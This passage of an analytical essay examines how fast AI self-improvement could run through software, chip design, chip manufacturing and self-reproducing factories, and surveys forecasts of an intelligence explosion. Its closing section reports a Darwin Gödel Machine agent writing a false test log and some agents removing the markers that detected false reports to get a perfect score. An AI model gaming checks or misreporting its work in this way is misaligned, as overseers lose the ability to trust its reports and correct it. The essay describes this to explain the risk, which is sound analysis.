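12/10 + 12 = 13.2 months

so the cycle is only 24 / 13.2 ≈ 1.8 times as fast. *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips* describes the dream of Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, who would like to ask a model for a new graphics chip and go skiing for a couple of days while it works. That would bring the total down to just over 12 months, and the speed-up would still be slightly less than 2.

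| Design | After tape-out | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 1 |
| 1.2 months | 12 months | 13.2 months | 1.8 |
| 1.2 months | 6 months | 7.2 months | 3.3 |
| 1.2 months | 1.2 months | 2.4 months | 10 |

Design can become ten times as fast only if verification and human review do too. If they take up half of the 12-month design phase and don't speed up, design still takes 6.6 months and the whole cycle becomes only 1.3 times as fast. Cutting them short is risky because a missed serious fault could force a second manufacturing pass. If that took five months, it would cancel almost half of the 10.8 months saved by designing ten times as fast.

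The schedule of OpenAI's Jalapeño chip suggests that the months after tape-out already matter more than those before it. OpenAI (2026) says the chip went from initial design to tape-out in nine months, with help from its own models and its partner Broadcom's experience. ServeTheHome (2026) reports the nine months began with the first circuit description, so they may leave out earlier architecture work. *‘This is how AI should be used’* (Roach, 2026) puts the saving at half the usual development time, but nobody has published an estimate of how much of that saving was due to AI. Samples were running in the lab by June 2026, OpenAI planned its first deployment for the end of the year, and Jon Peddie Research expects production to grow through 2027. Designing the chip ten times as fast would have shortened this schedule by about eight months.

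Companies can release chips more often than this by overlapping the work on successive generations. OpenAI's second generation was already far along in August 2026, before the first had gone into service. But overlapping does not shorten the wait for feedback, because the designers of the second chip had to make many of their decisions before anyone had used the first at scale. The models also keep changing, and those that OpenAI began using on Jalapeño in early 2025 will be more than two years old by the time large numbers of the chips are in use.

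Once design takes only weeks, further time savings must come from the months spent on fabrication, packaging, testing the first samples and slowly increasing production. Better design software can help by reducing faults in the designs sent to the factory, but it cannot make wafers move through the factory faster.

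## Chip manufacture and self-reproducing factories

Premise 6 concerns the chip-production loop, in which AI and robots build and run more chip factories. Each round needs machines that only a few companies make, manufacturing processes that take months, and buildings that take years to construct.

### From one design to a million chips

A chip starts as part of a silicon disc, or wafer. The factory builds the circuits in layers. For most layers, it deposits a film, coats it with a light-sensitive chemical, projects a pattern onto the coating and etches away the unwanted parts of the film. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML sells machines that print with it. ASML (2026) put its production capacity at about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. It plans to increase capacity by 30% in 2027 and is looking into another 30% increase in 2028, which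 would bring it to about 110 machines a year.

Euronews' *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up* (2026) reports that ASML still expects to fall short of demand in both years. Lapedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production* quotes an analyst who thinks TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, could get 38 machines in 2027 when it wants about 45. ASML has bottlenecks of its own. The Machine Behind AI, a website about the chip supply chain, lists Zeiss as the only maker of the optics and Trumpf as the only maker of the laser, and estimates that replacing Zeiss would take more than ten years.

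A wafer goes through an enormous number of steps. Meishi Journal's *3奈米晶圓廠建廠時程大解密* counts 1,500 to 2,000 for a 3-nanometre process. At 2 nanometres, the newest generation, a wafer typically spends 120 days in the factory, according to van Gerven (2025), in *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm*. Yield is the share of chips that work at the end. Suppose there are 1,500 steps and each one spoils a chip in a thousand. The yield is then

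0.999^1500 ≈ 22%

If each step spoils one chip in ten thousand, the yield is 86%. A factory can therefore nearly quadruple its output by making fewer mistakes, without buying more machines. Yield problems can also set a factory back by years. SemiAnalysis' *TSMC 3nm fab costs* reports that TSMC's first 3-nanometre process was hard to produce at a good yield, and that the company missed its usual two-year cycle.

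The next step is packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of fast memory. In 2025, the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90% of the world's supply, by value, of both this memory and the main packaging method, but only about 12% of advanced processor manufacturing, according to Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints*. Packaging then began to catch up. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* cites a projection that TSMC's packaging shortfall would narrow from 20% to 10% during 2026, with memory becoming the tighter constraint. In *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027. The shortage is so severe that customers have reportedly offered to pay for a supplier's production lines and EUV machines.

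The finished chips also need electricity. *Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with the analyst Dylan Patel, gives a ratio of 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt of AI chips. If a chip and its share of the servers and cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts, a million chips draw 1.5 gigawatts, about the output of a large power station. Making them would occupy roughly five EUV machines for a year.

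New chip factories take years to build and bring into production. TSMC started building its first Arizona factory in 2021 and reached volume production there at the end of 2024. For the second, it scheduled about 12 months just to install the equipment and begin production. But companies can build at many sites at once. TSMC planned to bring five 2-nanometre factories into production during 2026, its fastest expansion ever, according to TechNode's *TSMC accelerates 2nm expansion as AI demand surges* (2026).

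### What AI does in chip factories

The best-documented use is preparing masks. Many features on a chip are smaller than the wavelength of the light that prints them, so the light blurs and a mask in the exact shape of the circuit would print the wrong shape. Software has to work backwards from the circuit to a mask that will print it. Nvidia's cuLitho does this on graphics chips, and TSMC began using it in production in 2024. Nvidia says 500 of its systems can replace 40,000 conventional ones, and that a mask that used to take two weeks can be ready overnight.

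Most of that speed-up comes from graphics chips and rewritten algorithms. An AI model roughly doubles the speed again by proposing a nearly correct mask for a conventional program to finish. AI chips are therefore helping to make AI chips, but a company prepares a set of masks only once per design, and preparing them faster does not shorten the roughly four months it takes to make each wafer.

Chip makers also use machine learning on the production line. Image classifiers sort the defects that microscopes find, so that engineers can tell a harmless speck from a broken wire. Other models estimate the thickness of a film from a machine's sensor readings and adjust the settings for the next wafer. Scheduling programs decide which batch goes into which machine, which is hard because a wafer returns to the same types of machine dozens of times. Companies rarely publish how much these systems help,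 since they guard their yield data closely.

In a controlled experiment in 2023, Keren Kanarik and colleagues at Lam Research, which makes etching machines, had engineers and algorithms compete to find the settings for an etching step in a simulated factory. The engineers did better at the start, when there was little data and they could draw on experience, but the algorithms were much cheaper near the end, when the remaining errors were small. Having experts start and an algorithm finish cost half as much as using experts alone. The algorithms were not language models, and a current agent that has read the literature might do better at the start. But the result does show that the difficulty lies in narrowing down a huge number of settings when each data point is expensive.

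### Trial and error with matter

The Darwin Gödel Machine tried 80 rounds of changes to its own code in two weeks. If each round had needed a finished 2-nanometre wafer, 80 rounds would have taken

80 × 120 days ≈ 26 years

Engineers don't work quite like this, because they try many variations side by side and can test one step without completing the chip. Some of the delay also comes from how manufacturers choose to process wafers. Rapidus, a new Japanese manufacturer, processes every wafer singly instead of in batches, and van Gerven reports that it aims for a turnaround of 50 days, or 15 for urgent orders. At 15 days each, the 80 rounds would take a little over three years. Rapidus doesn't plan mass production until 2027, so nobody knows yet whether it can meet these targets with a good yield.

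Other delays are harder to shorten. *Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing* argues that even a perfect analyst would have to wait for data from production wafers. Concrete takes time to cure, and tests for faults that appear only after long use take a long time to run. A better analyst could learn more from each wafer, just as a better researcher could learn more from each training run, but simulations of plasma chemistry are not yet accurate enough to replace tests on real wafers.

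Much of the know-how is also missing from the files an AI could train on. Davidson and colleagues describe it as passing "from master to apprentice", between people who don't work at AI companies. Intel long dealt with this problem through a policy called Copy Exactly, under which each new factory copied every detail of the original that might affect the process, even if no one knew whether it did.

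Chip factories have handled wafers automatically for decades, moving them in sealed boxes on overhead rails and loading them into machines with robot arms. People still do the skilled manual work of installing, cleaning and repairing those machines. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts and arrives in about 40 freight containers. TSMC said in 2023 that a shortage of workers who could install such equipment had delayed its first Arizona factory, and it brought in technicians from Taiwan.

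Robots are not close to replacing these technicians. The robot maker Figure reported in 2025 that its humanoid robots had loaded over 90,000 sheet-metal parts at a BMW factory in eleven months. The robots repeated one movement, whereas a technician searching for a vacuum leak has to reach into a crowded machine and decide what to try next.

### A circuit board made by an agent

However, AI has begun to design, make and test objects simpler than chips. *JARVIS* (Zhou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that does this with a circuit board and then designs the next one. The agent uses Claude Opus 5.5, a robot arm, a desktop circuit printer, a machine that places components, and test instruments.

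A person asked in plain words for a filter that removes 60 Hz mains hum. The agent turned this request into numerical requirements, chose a textbook circuit and drew the board. It also scanned the bench, built a simulated copy of it, and rehearsed the whole job there with the same programs that would drive the real machines. The rehearsal exposed five defects before the agent had used any material. For example, the planned measurements would have missed the filter's narrow notch, so a good board would have failed the test. The printer would also have printed its warm-up pattern across the circuit.

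A person then approved the plan, and the agent completed all 42 steps in 2 hours 39 minutes with no further help, although someone stood by the emergency stop. The printer drew the wires in silver ink, the placement machine set 14 parts, and a heated bed melted the solder. When the printer did not detect a tool that the arm had mounted, the agent had the arm remove and reseat it until the printer detected it.

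The board cut the 60 Hz signal by 50.6 decibels, to about 1/340 of its size, which was more than the 40 decibels needed. But it failed one of the agent's own checks. A 1 Hz signal should pass through almost unchanged, but it lost about 14%, twice what the check allowed. The simulation had predicted about 5%. The agent traced the fault to the way the circuit interacted with whatever it was connected to. It then drew a corrected board and rehearsed the build, but did not carry it out.

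The loop ran once and stopped before the step that would have shown an improvement. The agent also wasn't making any of the hardware it runs on. The resistors, the capacitors and every machine on the bench came from outside, and six of the 14 parts were just gold contacts for the test. When one of the printer's controls froze, the agent accepted a position within 0.2 millimetres of the target. The layers of an advanced chip have to line up about a hundred thousand times more precisely.

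Zhou and colleagues point out that JARVIS differs from earlier automated laboratories because each new design changes the whole job. A robot chemist searching for a better mixture repeats the same steps with different quantities, whereas a new circuit needs a new print pattern, new part positions and a new test. The agent wrote the programs for all of these.

Heating and cooling took 93 of the run's 159 minutes, and the arm's movements took 33. Even an infinitely fast model would therefore have needed more than two hours to make the board.

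### Von Neumann's threshold

In the 1940s, John von Neumann asked what a machine would need to make a complete copy of itself. According to Turing Post, he identified a threshold of complexity below which a machine can only make things simpler than itself, and above which it can make things at least as complex as itself. Ordinary factories are below the threshold in this sense, because a car factory makes cars rather than other car factories.

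His design for a machine above the threshold has four parts:

- a constructor, which builds any machine from a description of it
- a copier, which duplicates descriptions
- a controller, which runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the new description into the new machine
- a description of the other three parts

The constructor follows the description as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. The description therefore never has to contain a description of itself, which would cause an infinite regress. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways.

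The design also allows trial and error. If the description includes a tool that the machine doesn't need for reproduction, an error in the description of that tool passes to the offspring as a variation, which may be an improvement. An error in the description of the constructor will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce.

Von Neumann imagined a self-reproducing machine in a reservoir of ready-made parts that it only had to find and join. JARVIS similarly took ready-made components from tape feeders. A real self-reproducing factory would also have to make the parts and the machines that make them, starting from ore and sunlight. No single factory does this, and the smallest system that comes close today is most of the world economy, including its human workers.

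### The industrial explosion

That system would be above the threshold if robots and AI could do all the work people do in it. Binder (2026) asks in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* how fast it could then grow. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, because more factories would be of little use without workers to staff them. An economy that manufactures its own workers could put nearly all its output into growth.

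Von Neumann also supplied the method for this calculation. For any growth rate g, every good has to satisfy

yearly output ≥ amount used up in production + amount that replaces worn-out equipment + g × amount in the existing stock of equipment

The fastest possible growth rate is the largest g that satisfies this for all goods at once, with the best mix of industries. Binder took the quantities from US government tables of what 402 industries bought from one another in 2017, then replaced workers with robots and computer chips. The resulting economy doubles about once a year with no new technology.

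The cost of robots hardly affects the doubling time. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour at $30 an hour saves about $263,000 a year, so it pays for itself in six weeks. Even if robots and the computing power to run them cost ten times as much, the doubling time would be just over two years with factories running at their current hours, according to Binder's longer account, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*.

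Construction delays matter more. In a simple version with one kind of equipment, suppose the stock would grow at a rate of 0.8 a year if new equipment worked immediately, which means doubling in about 10 months. If it takes L years to start working, the equipment that arrives today was ordered when the economy was smaller, and the growth rate falls to

g = 0.8 × e^(−gL)

Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Because builders add materials gradually, the average part of a six-month project waits only about three months for the project to finish. This makes L = 0.25 years and the doubling time about 12 months. If everything took three years to build, as an advanced chip factory can, L would be 1.5 years and the doubling time would rise to about 20 months.

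These figures assume an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Today's economy has few robots and many businesses, such as restaurants, that do not make industrial equipment. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double the first time. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two.

The main assumption is the first one, that AI can do all the work. Binder defends it partly by arguing that the problem has always been controlling the machines. Industrial robot arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for half a century, and people have long done delicate work, including surgery, through remote-controlled machines. These examples show that machines can do many skilled jobs under human control, but not how soon AI will control them as well as people do. Judging by the robots in today's factories, most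 of the progress needed for that is still to come.

### A thousandfold in ten years or in five

If capacity doubles every year, ten doublings multiply it by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, so a thousandfold increase takes ten years. Now suppose that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 0.8 times as long as the last. All the doublings together take

1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5 years

and the first ten take about four and a half. As with the software loop, the infinite series is only arithmetic. The sixth doubling would take 120 days, the same time as a single 2-nanometre wafer spends in the factory today. After that, the factories would have to double faster than they now finish a chip.

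There are some reasons to expect doubling times to shorten. Davidson and colleagues argue that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, so even slight improvements in the robots would speed up growth. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder assumes the automated economy can change its methods, for example by using cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months. Overcoming Bias' *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* estimates that humanity's doubling time fell from 250,000 years under foraging to a thousand under farming and fifteen under industry. But those falls were two jumps between long periods of steady growth, so they are not examples of each doubling being slightly shorter than the last.

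### What could stop the doubling

Material shortages are unlikely to stop growth early. Mining accounts for only about 1% of output, so even much poorer ores would barely slow growth. Oil is the exception, because the cheap reserves would run out once the economy had grown several-fold.

Energy is a tighter limit. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* calculates how long each industry's equipment takes to make up for everything that went into it, and energy takes the longest. A commenter on a related essay, *The Industrial Explosion*, points out that if a solar panel needs a year to generate the energy used to make it, a solar-powered factory that uses all its energy to make new panels can't double in less than about eight months. Binder finds that, at today's costs, an economy without fossil fuels would take closer to two years than one to double.

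Governments could refuse permits. Binder replies that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, and that any country that allowed it would soon be far richer than those that did not. This argument is more convincing for steel than for advanced chips. The Dutch government, under American pressure, stopped ASML from exporting EUV machines to China in 2019, and China could not buy them elsewhere.

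The most serious threat to premise 6 is a part that the loop cannot make for itself. Suppose each new chip factory needs EUV machines from a supplier that still depends on human experts, and that this supplier grows by 30% a year, as ASML plans to do in 2027. However fast everything else grows, advanced chip production that uses the machines in the same way will eventually double only once every

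ln 2 / ln 1.3 ≈ 2.6 years

and a thousandfold increase will take 26 years instead of ten.

Readers of Binder's Part 1 raised this objection. Binder replied that chip-making is a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that an industry with long delays can start more projects earlier. Binder also admitted that he or she had not studied the question in detail, and that the tables might hide a chip bottleneck inside a larger industry. Another reader pointed out that older kinds of chip don't need EUV and would be much easier to scale up.

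Both answers help the industrial explosion more than they help the chip-production loop. By Binder's central estimate, one AI server could replace over a hundred workers, so a huge robot workforce might need relatively few advanced chips, though the underlying estimate of computing power is uncertain by a factor of thousands. But a loop meant to produce more AI needs the chips to run that AI. Older chips would do less work for the same electricity, and electricity is already the slowest input to expand.

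A more general reply is that people could do the tasks that aren't automated. Binder argues that if one task in 20 still needed people, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. That works for tasks that most people can learn quickly, but polishing mirrors for ASML is not one of them. The 30% is also what can be achieved now, when customers are offering to pay for the machines in advance. Whether AI could raise it depends on how much of the delay comes from a shortage of skilled people and how much from the time it takes to polish a mirror, measure it and polish it again.

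## How fast the loops could run together

A round of the software loop takes weeks or months, a new chip takes a year or two, and a new factory takes longer. How fast AI could improve therefore depends on which loops are running and in what order they start. Davidson and colleagues work this out in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*.

### Three loops and three explosions

They expect AI to take over software research first. The work is entirely virtual, and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Results also come back sooner than in the other loops, so a company in a hurry has the most reason to automate it. They expect chip technology, the research done at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, to come second because the jobs are more varied and many ideas need a physical experiment. Chip production comes last because it needs robots for everything from mining to maintenance,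 and robotics has been one of the slower areas of AI to progress.

Software research would continue after AI started improving chips, so the effects of the loops would add up. This gives three types of explosion. The table shows the room for improvement in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency.

| | Software explosion | AI-technology explosion | Full-stack explosion |
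|---|---|---|---|
| Loops running | Software | Software and chip technology | All three |
| Longest delay in a round | Months, to train a model | Many months, to make new chips | Years, to build factories |
| Chance that progress accelerates | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Room for improvement | 10¹² times | 10¹⁸ times | 10²³ times |

The chances apply once AI does all the work in the relevant loops. They don't account for regulation, war and other human obstacles, so the overall chances are lower.

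The estimates of room for improvement are rough, and another version of the paper gives 10¹³ for software. Davidson and colleagues assume that training the first AI to match top human experts will take 10²⁹ operations, while a person learns with about 10²⁴. Closing that gap would make software 10⁵ times as efficient, and they guess that a further factor of 10⁷ is possible. The 10²⁹ figure may already be out of date, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations. If a model trained with about 10²⁶ operations matches top experts, software will already have improved by a factor of 1,000 before the loop is fully automatic, leaving room for about 30 more doublings.

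Chips could become about a million times as efficient before they reach Landauer's limit, the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit. Only about a 100-fold gain seems possible with the present kind of chip. Chip production could grow 100,000-fold using the energy available on Earth, and a billion times more if solar collectors in space captured all the sun's output.

### Why a weak software loop could still run away

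Software alone accelerates only if r is above 1. Suppose r is 0.7, so that each doubling of research effort yields 0.7 doublings of software efficiency and the loop slows down. Now let AI do chip research as well, and suppose that each doubling of effort there yields 0.5 doublings of computing power. Software that is twice as efficient, on chips that are twice as fast, can run four times as many AI researchers. The gains therefore add up, and one doubling of researchers produces

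0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 doublings

of the capacity to run them. The two loops accelerate together although each would slow down on its own.

The actual figure for chips may be well above 0.5, since the historical ratio is about five. But that ratio counts all the inputs to hardware research, including laboratories, and AI that does only cognitive work would supply just some of them. Davidson and colleagues therefore expect a lower figure, though probably still above 1. They give the chip-technology loop a 65% chance of accelerating by itself, compared with 50% for the software loop. If the two outcomes were independent, there would be an 82.5% chance that at least one loop was strong enough. Their estimate for the pair is 75%, which implies that they expect the outcomes to be somewhat correlated.

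The chip-production loop is stronger in principle. As long as robots can make every essential part, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so each doubling leads to one more. Any improvement in software or design then raises that number above one.

Even a loop that is strong enough to accelerate may start slowly. Davidson and colleagues describe three courses of events that they find fairly plausible:

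- **Gradual.** Software and chip technology are too weak to accelerate. Growth starts at about the pace of 2020 to 2024, with all three loops running, and eventually reaches a doubling time of months or less.
- **Bumpy.** Software improves about a thousandfold in a burst, then slows, and further progress has to wait for hardware.
- **Rapid.** Software improves at least a millionfold within months, and the resulting AI finds ways to shorten the delays in making chips before the software gains run out.

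One proposed upper limit on speed is effective compute that doubles every day, roughly 100 times as fast as its recent growth of about tenfold a year. Developers can test some software improvements in a day, and a fruit fly population, brains included, can double in days. This shows that matter can reproduce that quickly, but it is poor evidence about chip factories, because a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs.

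### Who would hold the power

The leading companies already have everything a software explosion needs. Davidson and colleagues think it would most likely happen in the United States, where most of the chips and leading developers are. If it went far enough, one country or even one company could gain a large lead over everyone else.

Once progress depends on better chips, the companies that make them gain influence, and so do the governments of the places where they are based: Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. A full-stack explosion would spread power most widely. It would favour countries that can build mines, power stations and factories quickly, such as China and the Gulf states. Perhaps it would also favour authoritarian governments in general, since they can override local objections.

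The value of r therefore also affects how much power suppliers and their governments have over AI development. If r is well below 1, the leading AI company can't get far without its suppliers, and they can refuse to sell or their governments can block sales, as the Dutch government did with EUV machines for China. If r is well above 1, suppliers may have little influence until the software explosion is over.

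### When AI could take over the research

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research that year. Its members had since moved their forecasts to later dates, but METR's assessment of Anthropic led most of them to return to earlier ones. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from that assessment that progress at Anthropic is now 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

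The forecasters try to predict when a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will arrive. A company that had one would rather fire all its human researchers than employ the best in the world without any AI. All of the forecasters now think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

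They reached these dates by several methods:

| Method | Date of the AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
| Straight-line growth in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the speed-up that each extra benchmark point brings | July or December 2027 |
| Trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
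| Trend in the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods rely on many of the same sources: one company's benchmark index, its reports about its own work, and METR's estimate. In August, the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model gave less than a 4% chance that a speed-up as large as METR's estimate would occur by November. The mismatch is evidence against the model, but also a reason to doubt the estimate, which METR thought could be far off.

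Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks there is a more than 60% chance that a model will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. He imagines telling a system to make a better version of itself and having it do so without further help. This forecast could come true without premise 4, because a model would fulfil it by training one slightly better successor, even if the next successor took twice as long. But AI would have to come up with the ideas and judge which are worth the computing power, and people still do much of that.

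Cotra goes further and considers what follows if the acceleration compounds. The naive extrapolation, in Cotra's words, implies superintelligence within a year. A simple calculation gives a feel for why. At double the old pace, what used to be a year of progress takes six months. If each such step doubles the pace again, the next takes three months and the one after that six weeks:

6 + 3 + 1.5 + … = 12 months

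If each step raises the pace by only 30%, the same calculation gives 26 months. If the pace stops rising, there is no explosion.

Cotra also describes an opposing effect. Faster progress uses up the easier discoveries sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep increasing just to hold progress at double the old pace. If the pace stayed at double for a year, AI would still have become a good deal more useful in that year.

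### What would happen after that

Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that automated research would set off an explosion soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10% to 20% chance of an explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reports Erdil's estimate as around 20%. The disagreement is about the software loop, with the stock of chips and real-world data held fixed. An explosion would require AI to keep getting more out of both, over many orders of magnitude, until about ten years of progress fitted into six months. Erdil does not think the evidence supports much confidence in that.

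Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the other guest, puts the chance above 50%. He expects the weaknesses of present AI, such as needing far more data than a person does, to disappear quickly once AI does the research. For that to happen, AI would have to take over the research while it still has those weaknesses.

Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation presumably covers much more than AI research, so the two sides are closer than the 13-year gap between 2027 and 2040 suggests. Both men also think that even the lower chance is high enough to need a plan.

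*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) treats the date of automation and the chance of an explosion as separate questions. The evidence from Anthropic moved Davidson strongly towards earlier automation but only moderately towards an explosion. In Davidson's account, the loop has three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more research produces better AI. Anyone who accepts that progress has sped up has to conclude that at least one link is stronger than they thought. Someone who denies that AI caused the speed-up, for instance, should conclude that improvements were easier to find than expected.

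Scarce computing power would limit the second link. Davidson argues that a doubled pace of progress rules out the strictest views of this limit, though the limit could still slow progress later. The doubled pace rules out those views only if the extra progress came from labour. One critic of METR's estimate argues that Anthropic's researchers also had much more computing power for experiments. If so, a strict limit could still be consistent with the doubled pace.

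In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes society. A drug that AI designs in a week still has to go through years of clinical trials. They want to speed up the trials too.

This view applies more to chip factories than to the software loop, which runs inside companies that can change their own procedures quickly. They object to forecasts of a fast software loop for a different reason. Most tests of AI research use tasks with easily checked answers, and they see a widening gap between AI performance on those tasks and on open-ended work. When they had leading agents do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models, which should show whether the gap is closing.

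The forecasts depend on different assumptions, so different observations would count against them:

| Forecast | What it depends on | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues: AI replaces the best AI researchers in 2027 | Premises 2 and 3: research judgement improves along with benchmark scores | Scores keep rising, but models still lose to researchers' better decisions |
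| Clark: over 60% for a model that trains its successor by the end of 2028 | Premises 1 to 3, with no human ideas | In 2028, people still choose what goes into each new model |
| Cotra: compounding could bring superintelligence within a year | Premise 4 | Progress stays at about double the old pace through 2027 |
| Erdil: about 20% for an explosion before 2029 | Premise 4 probably fails on a fixed stock of chips | A company's progress keeps accelerating while its computing power stays flat |
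| Kapoor and colleagues: institutions set the pace of AI's effects | Premise 2 is weak for open-ended work, and organisations change slowly | Reviewers accept agents' research, and hospitals and factories reorganise within months |

### How little data the steepest curves have

METR's trend for Anthropic since October 2025 uses only a few models, and some of those are closely related. dprkay points out that two of the unreleased models on METR's graph have the same dates as released ones, which suggests they are versions of the same trained models. Their scores differ from the released models' scores by less than two points, or about three weeks of progress at the recent pace, so the two unreleased models add little independent evidence about the trend.

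The extrapolations then magnify any error. When Lifland and colleagues made their model match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November, it predicted the AI researcher for February 2027. When they also made it match a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the predicted date moved later, because growth between the two points was slower than they had assumed in the model.

An extrapolation from those two points depends heavily on the second. From May to November, the extra progress due to AI rose from 20% to 70%, doubling every 3.3 months. If that continued, AI would make progress ten times as fast in about another 12 months. METR's range for the overall pace was 1.3 to 3 times the old one. If AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.06 to 1.4 times the old one, so the speed-up due to AI would be between 1.3 / 1.06 ≈ 1.2 and 3 / 1.4 ≈ 2.1. If it is 2.1, the extra progress has doubled every 2.4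 months since May, and progress would be ten times as fast in about seven months. If it is 1.2, the speed-up is the same as in May, so there is no growth to extrapolate.

An earlier forecast by the same group has the same sensitivity. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to date an AI that could replace a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers twice as fast in August, that the part of this figure above 1 doubled every 5 months, and that a 20-fold speed-up would be enough. The time required is

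log₂(19 / 1) × 5 ≈ 21 months

which gives May 2028. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from Anthropic's staff surveys, the answer is November 2027. With a starting speed-up of 1.2, the top of the range that METR had measured by experiment, it is May 2029. METR thought its own range was too low, but the spread of a year and a half comes entirely from published estimates.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the new forecasts but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, partly because small changes in acceleration shift the dates so much. Mowshowitz would still be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

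A single new method can also steepen a trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability and attributed the acceleration to reasoning models.

### The record of earlier forecasts

Thin data justifies wide uncertainty, but not an expectation of slow progress. Most people who expected slow progress over the past two years were wrong. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with events. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting world politics, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months.

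The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a survey from December 2024, over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had given a 7% chance of this by the end of 2027. Todd had also predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, but the best models reached 94% by September.

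The AI Futures Project made a similar mistake about its own subject. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the forecast date for the full automation of coding three to five years later, largely because the group now expected AI research to speed up less before then. Eleven months later, the group moved its dates earlier, mainly because research had sped up more than it expected. *AI 2027*, which many people considered extreme, has been one of the more accurate forecasts. In August, the group judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace.

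Some forecasts were accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for the end of 2025 was almost exactly right on FrontierMath (40%, against an actual 40.7%) and on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering. It was fairly close on two other benchmarks and 20 points too low on a test of hacking. These forecasters looked only one year ahead, and an error in a growth rate builds up less over one year than over several.

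The missed forecasts also have a common cause, so they are closer to one wrong guess than to a dozen. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and many forecasts fell between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue were all too low. These misses are weak evidence about whether the trend will steepen again.

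The errors were concentrated in work that a computer can check, where premise 2 is strongest. Forecasts about the wider economy were much more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected little effect on GDP and employment by now, and there has been little so far.

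## What repeated selection does to goals and safeguards

A self-improvement loop keeps the versions that score well, whatever the reason for the score. Over many rounds, this can weaken any quality that nobody tests for, including honesty and the refusal to do harm. Later versions can also inherit a fault, because each version helps make the next. Since programs are easy to copy, the fault can spread widely before anyone notices.

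### Selection for the score

Sakana AI reports that an agent produced by the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote a false log, which made it look as if the agent had run a set of tests and passed them. The log became part of the text the agent was working from, so the agent later treated its own changes as tested. The experimenters then had the system try to raise a score for avoiding such false reports. Many of its solutions dealt with the problem, but in some cases an agent removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect false reports. One such agent got a perfect score, even though the instructions forbade removing the markers.

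This can happen without any intention to deceive. Suppose that one edit in a hundred disables a detector by accident. Over 80 rounds, the chance of at least one such edit is

1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 55%

If a real repair raises the score to 90% and disabling the detector raises it to 100%, the loop will rank the disabled detector first. So even if a change like this rarely arises by accident, selection makes it a likely outcome. A model that understands the scoring code can also disable the detector deliberately.

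The experimenters caught the tampering easily because the system kept a record of every change. But someone has to read the record, and at Anthropic human review already can't keep up with the code Claude writes.

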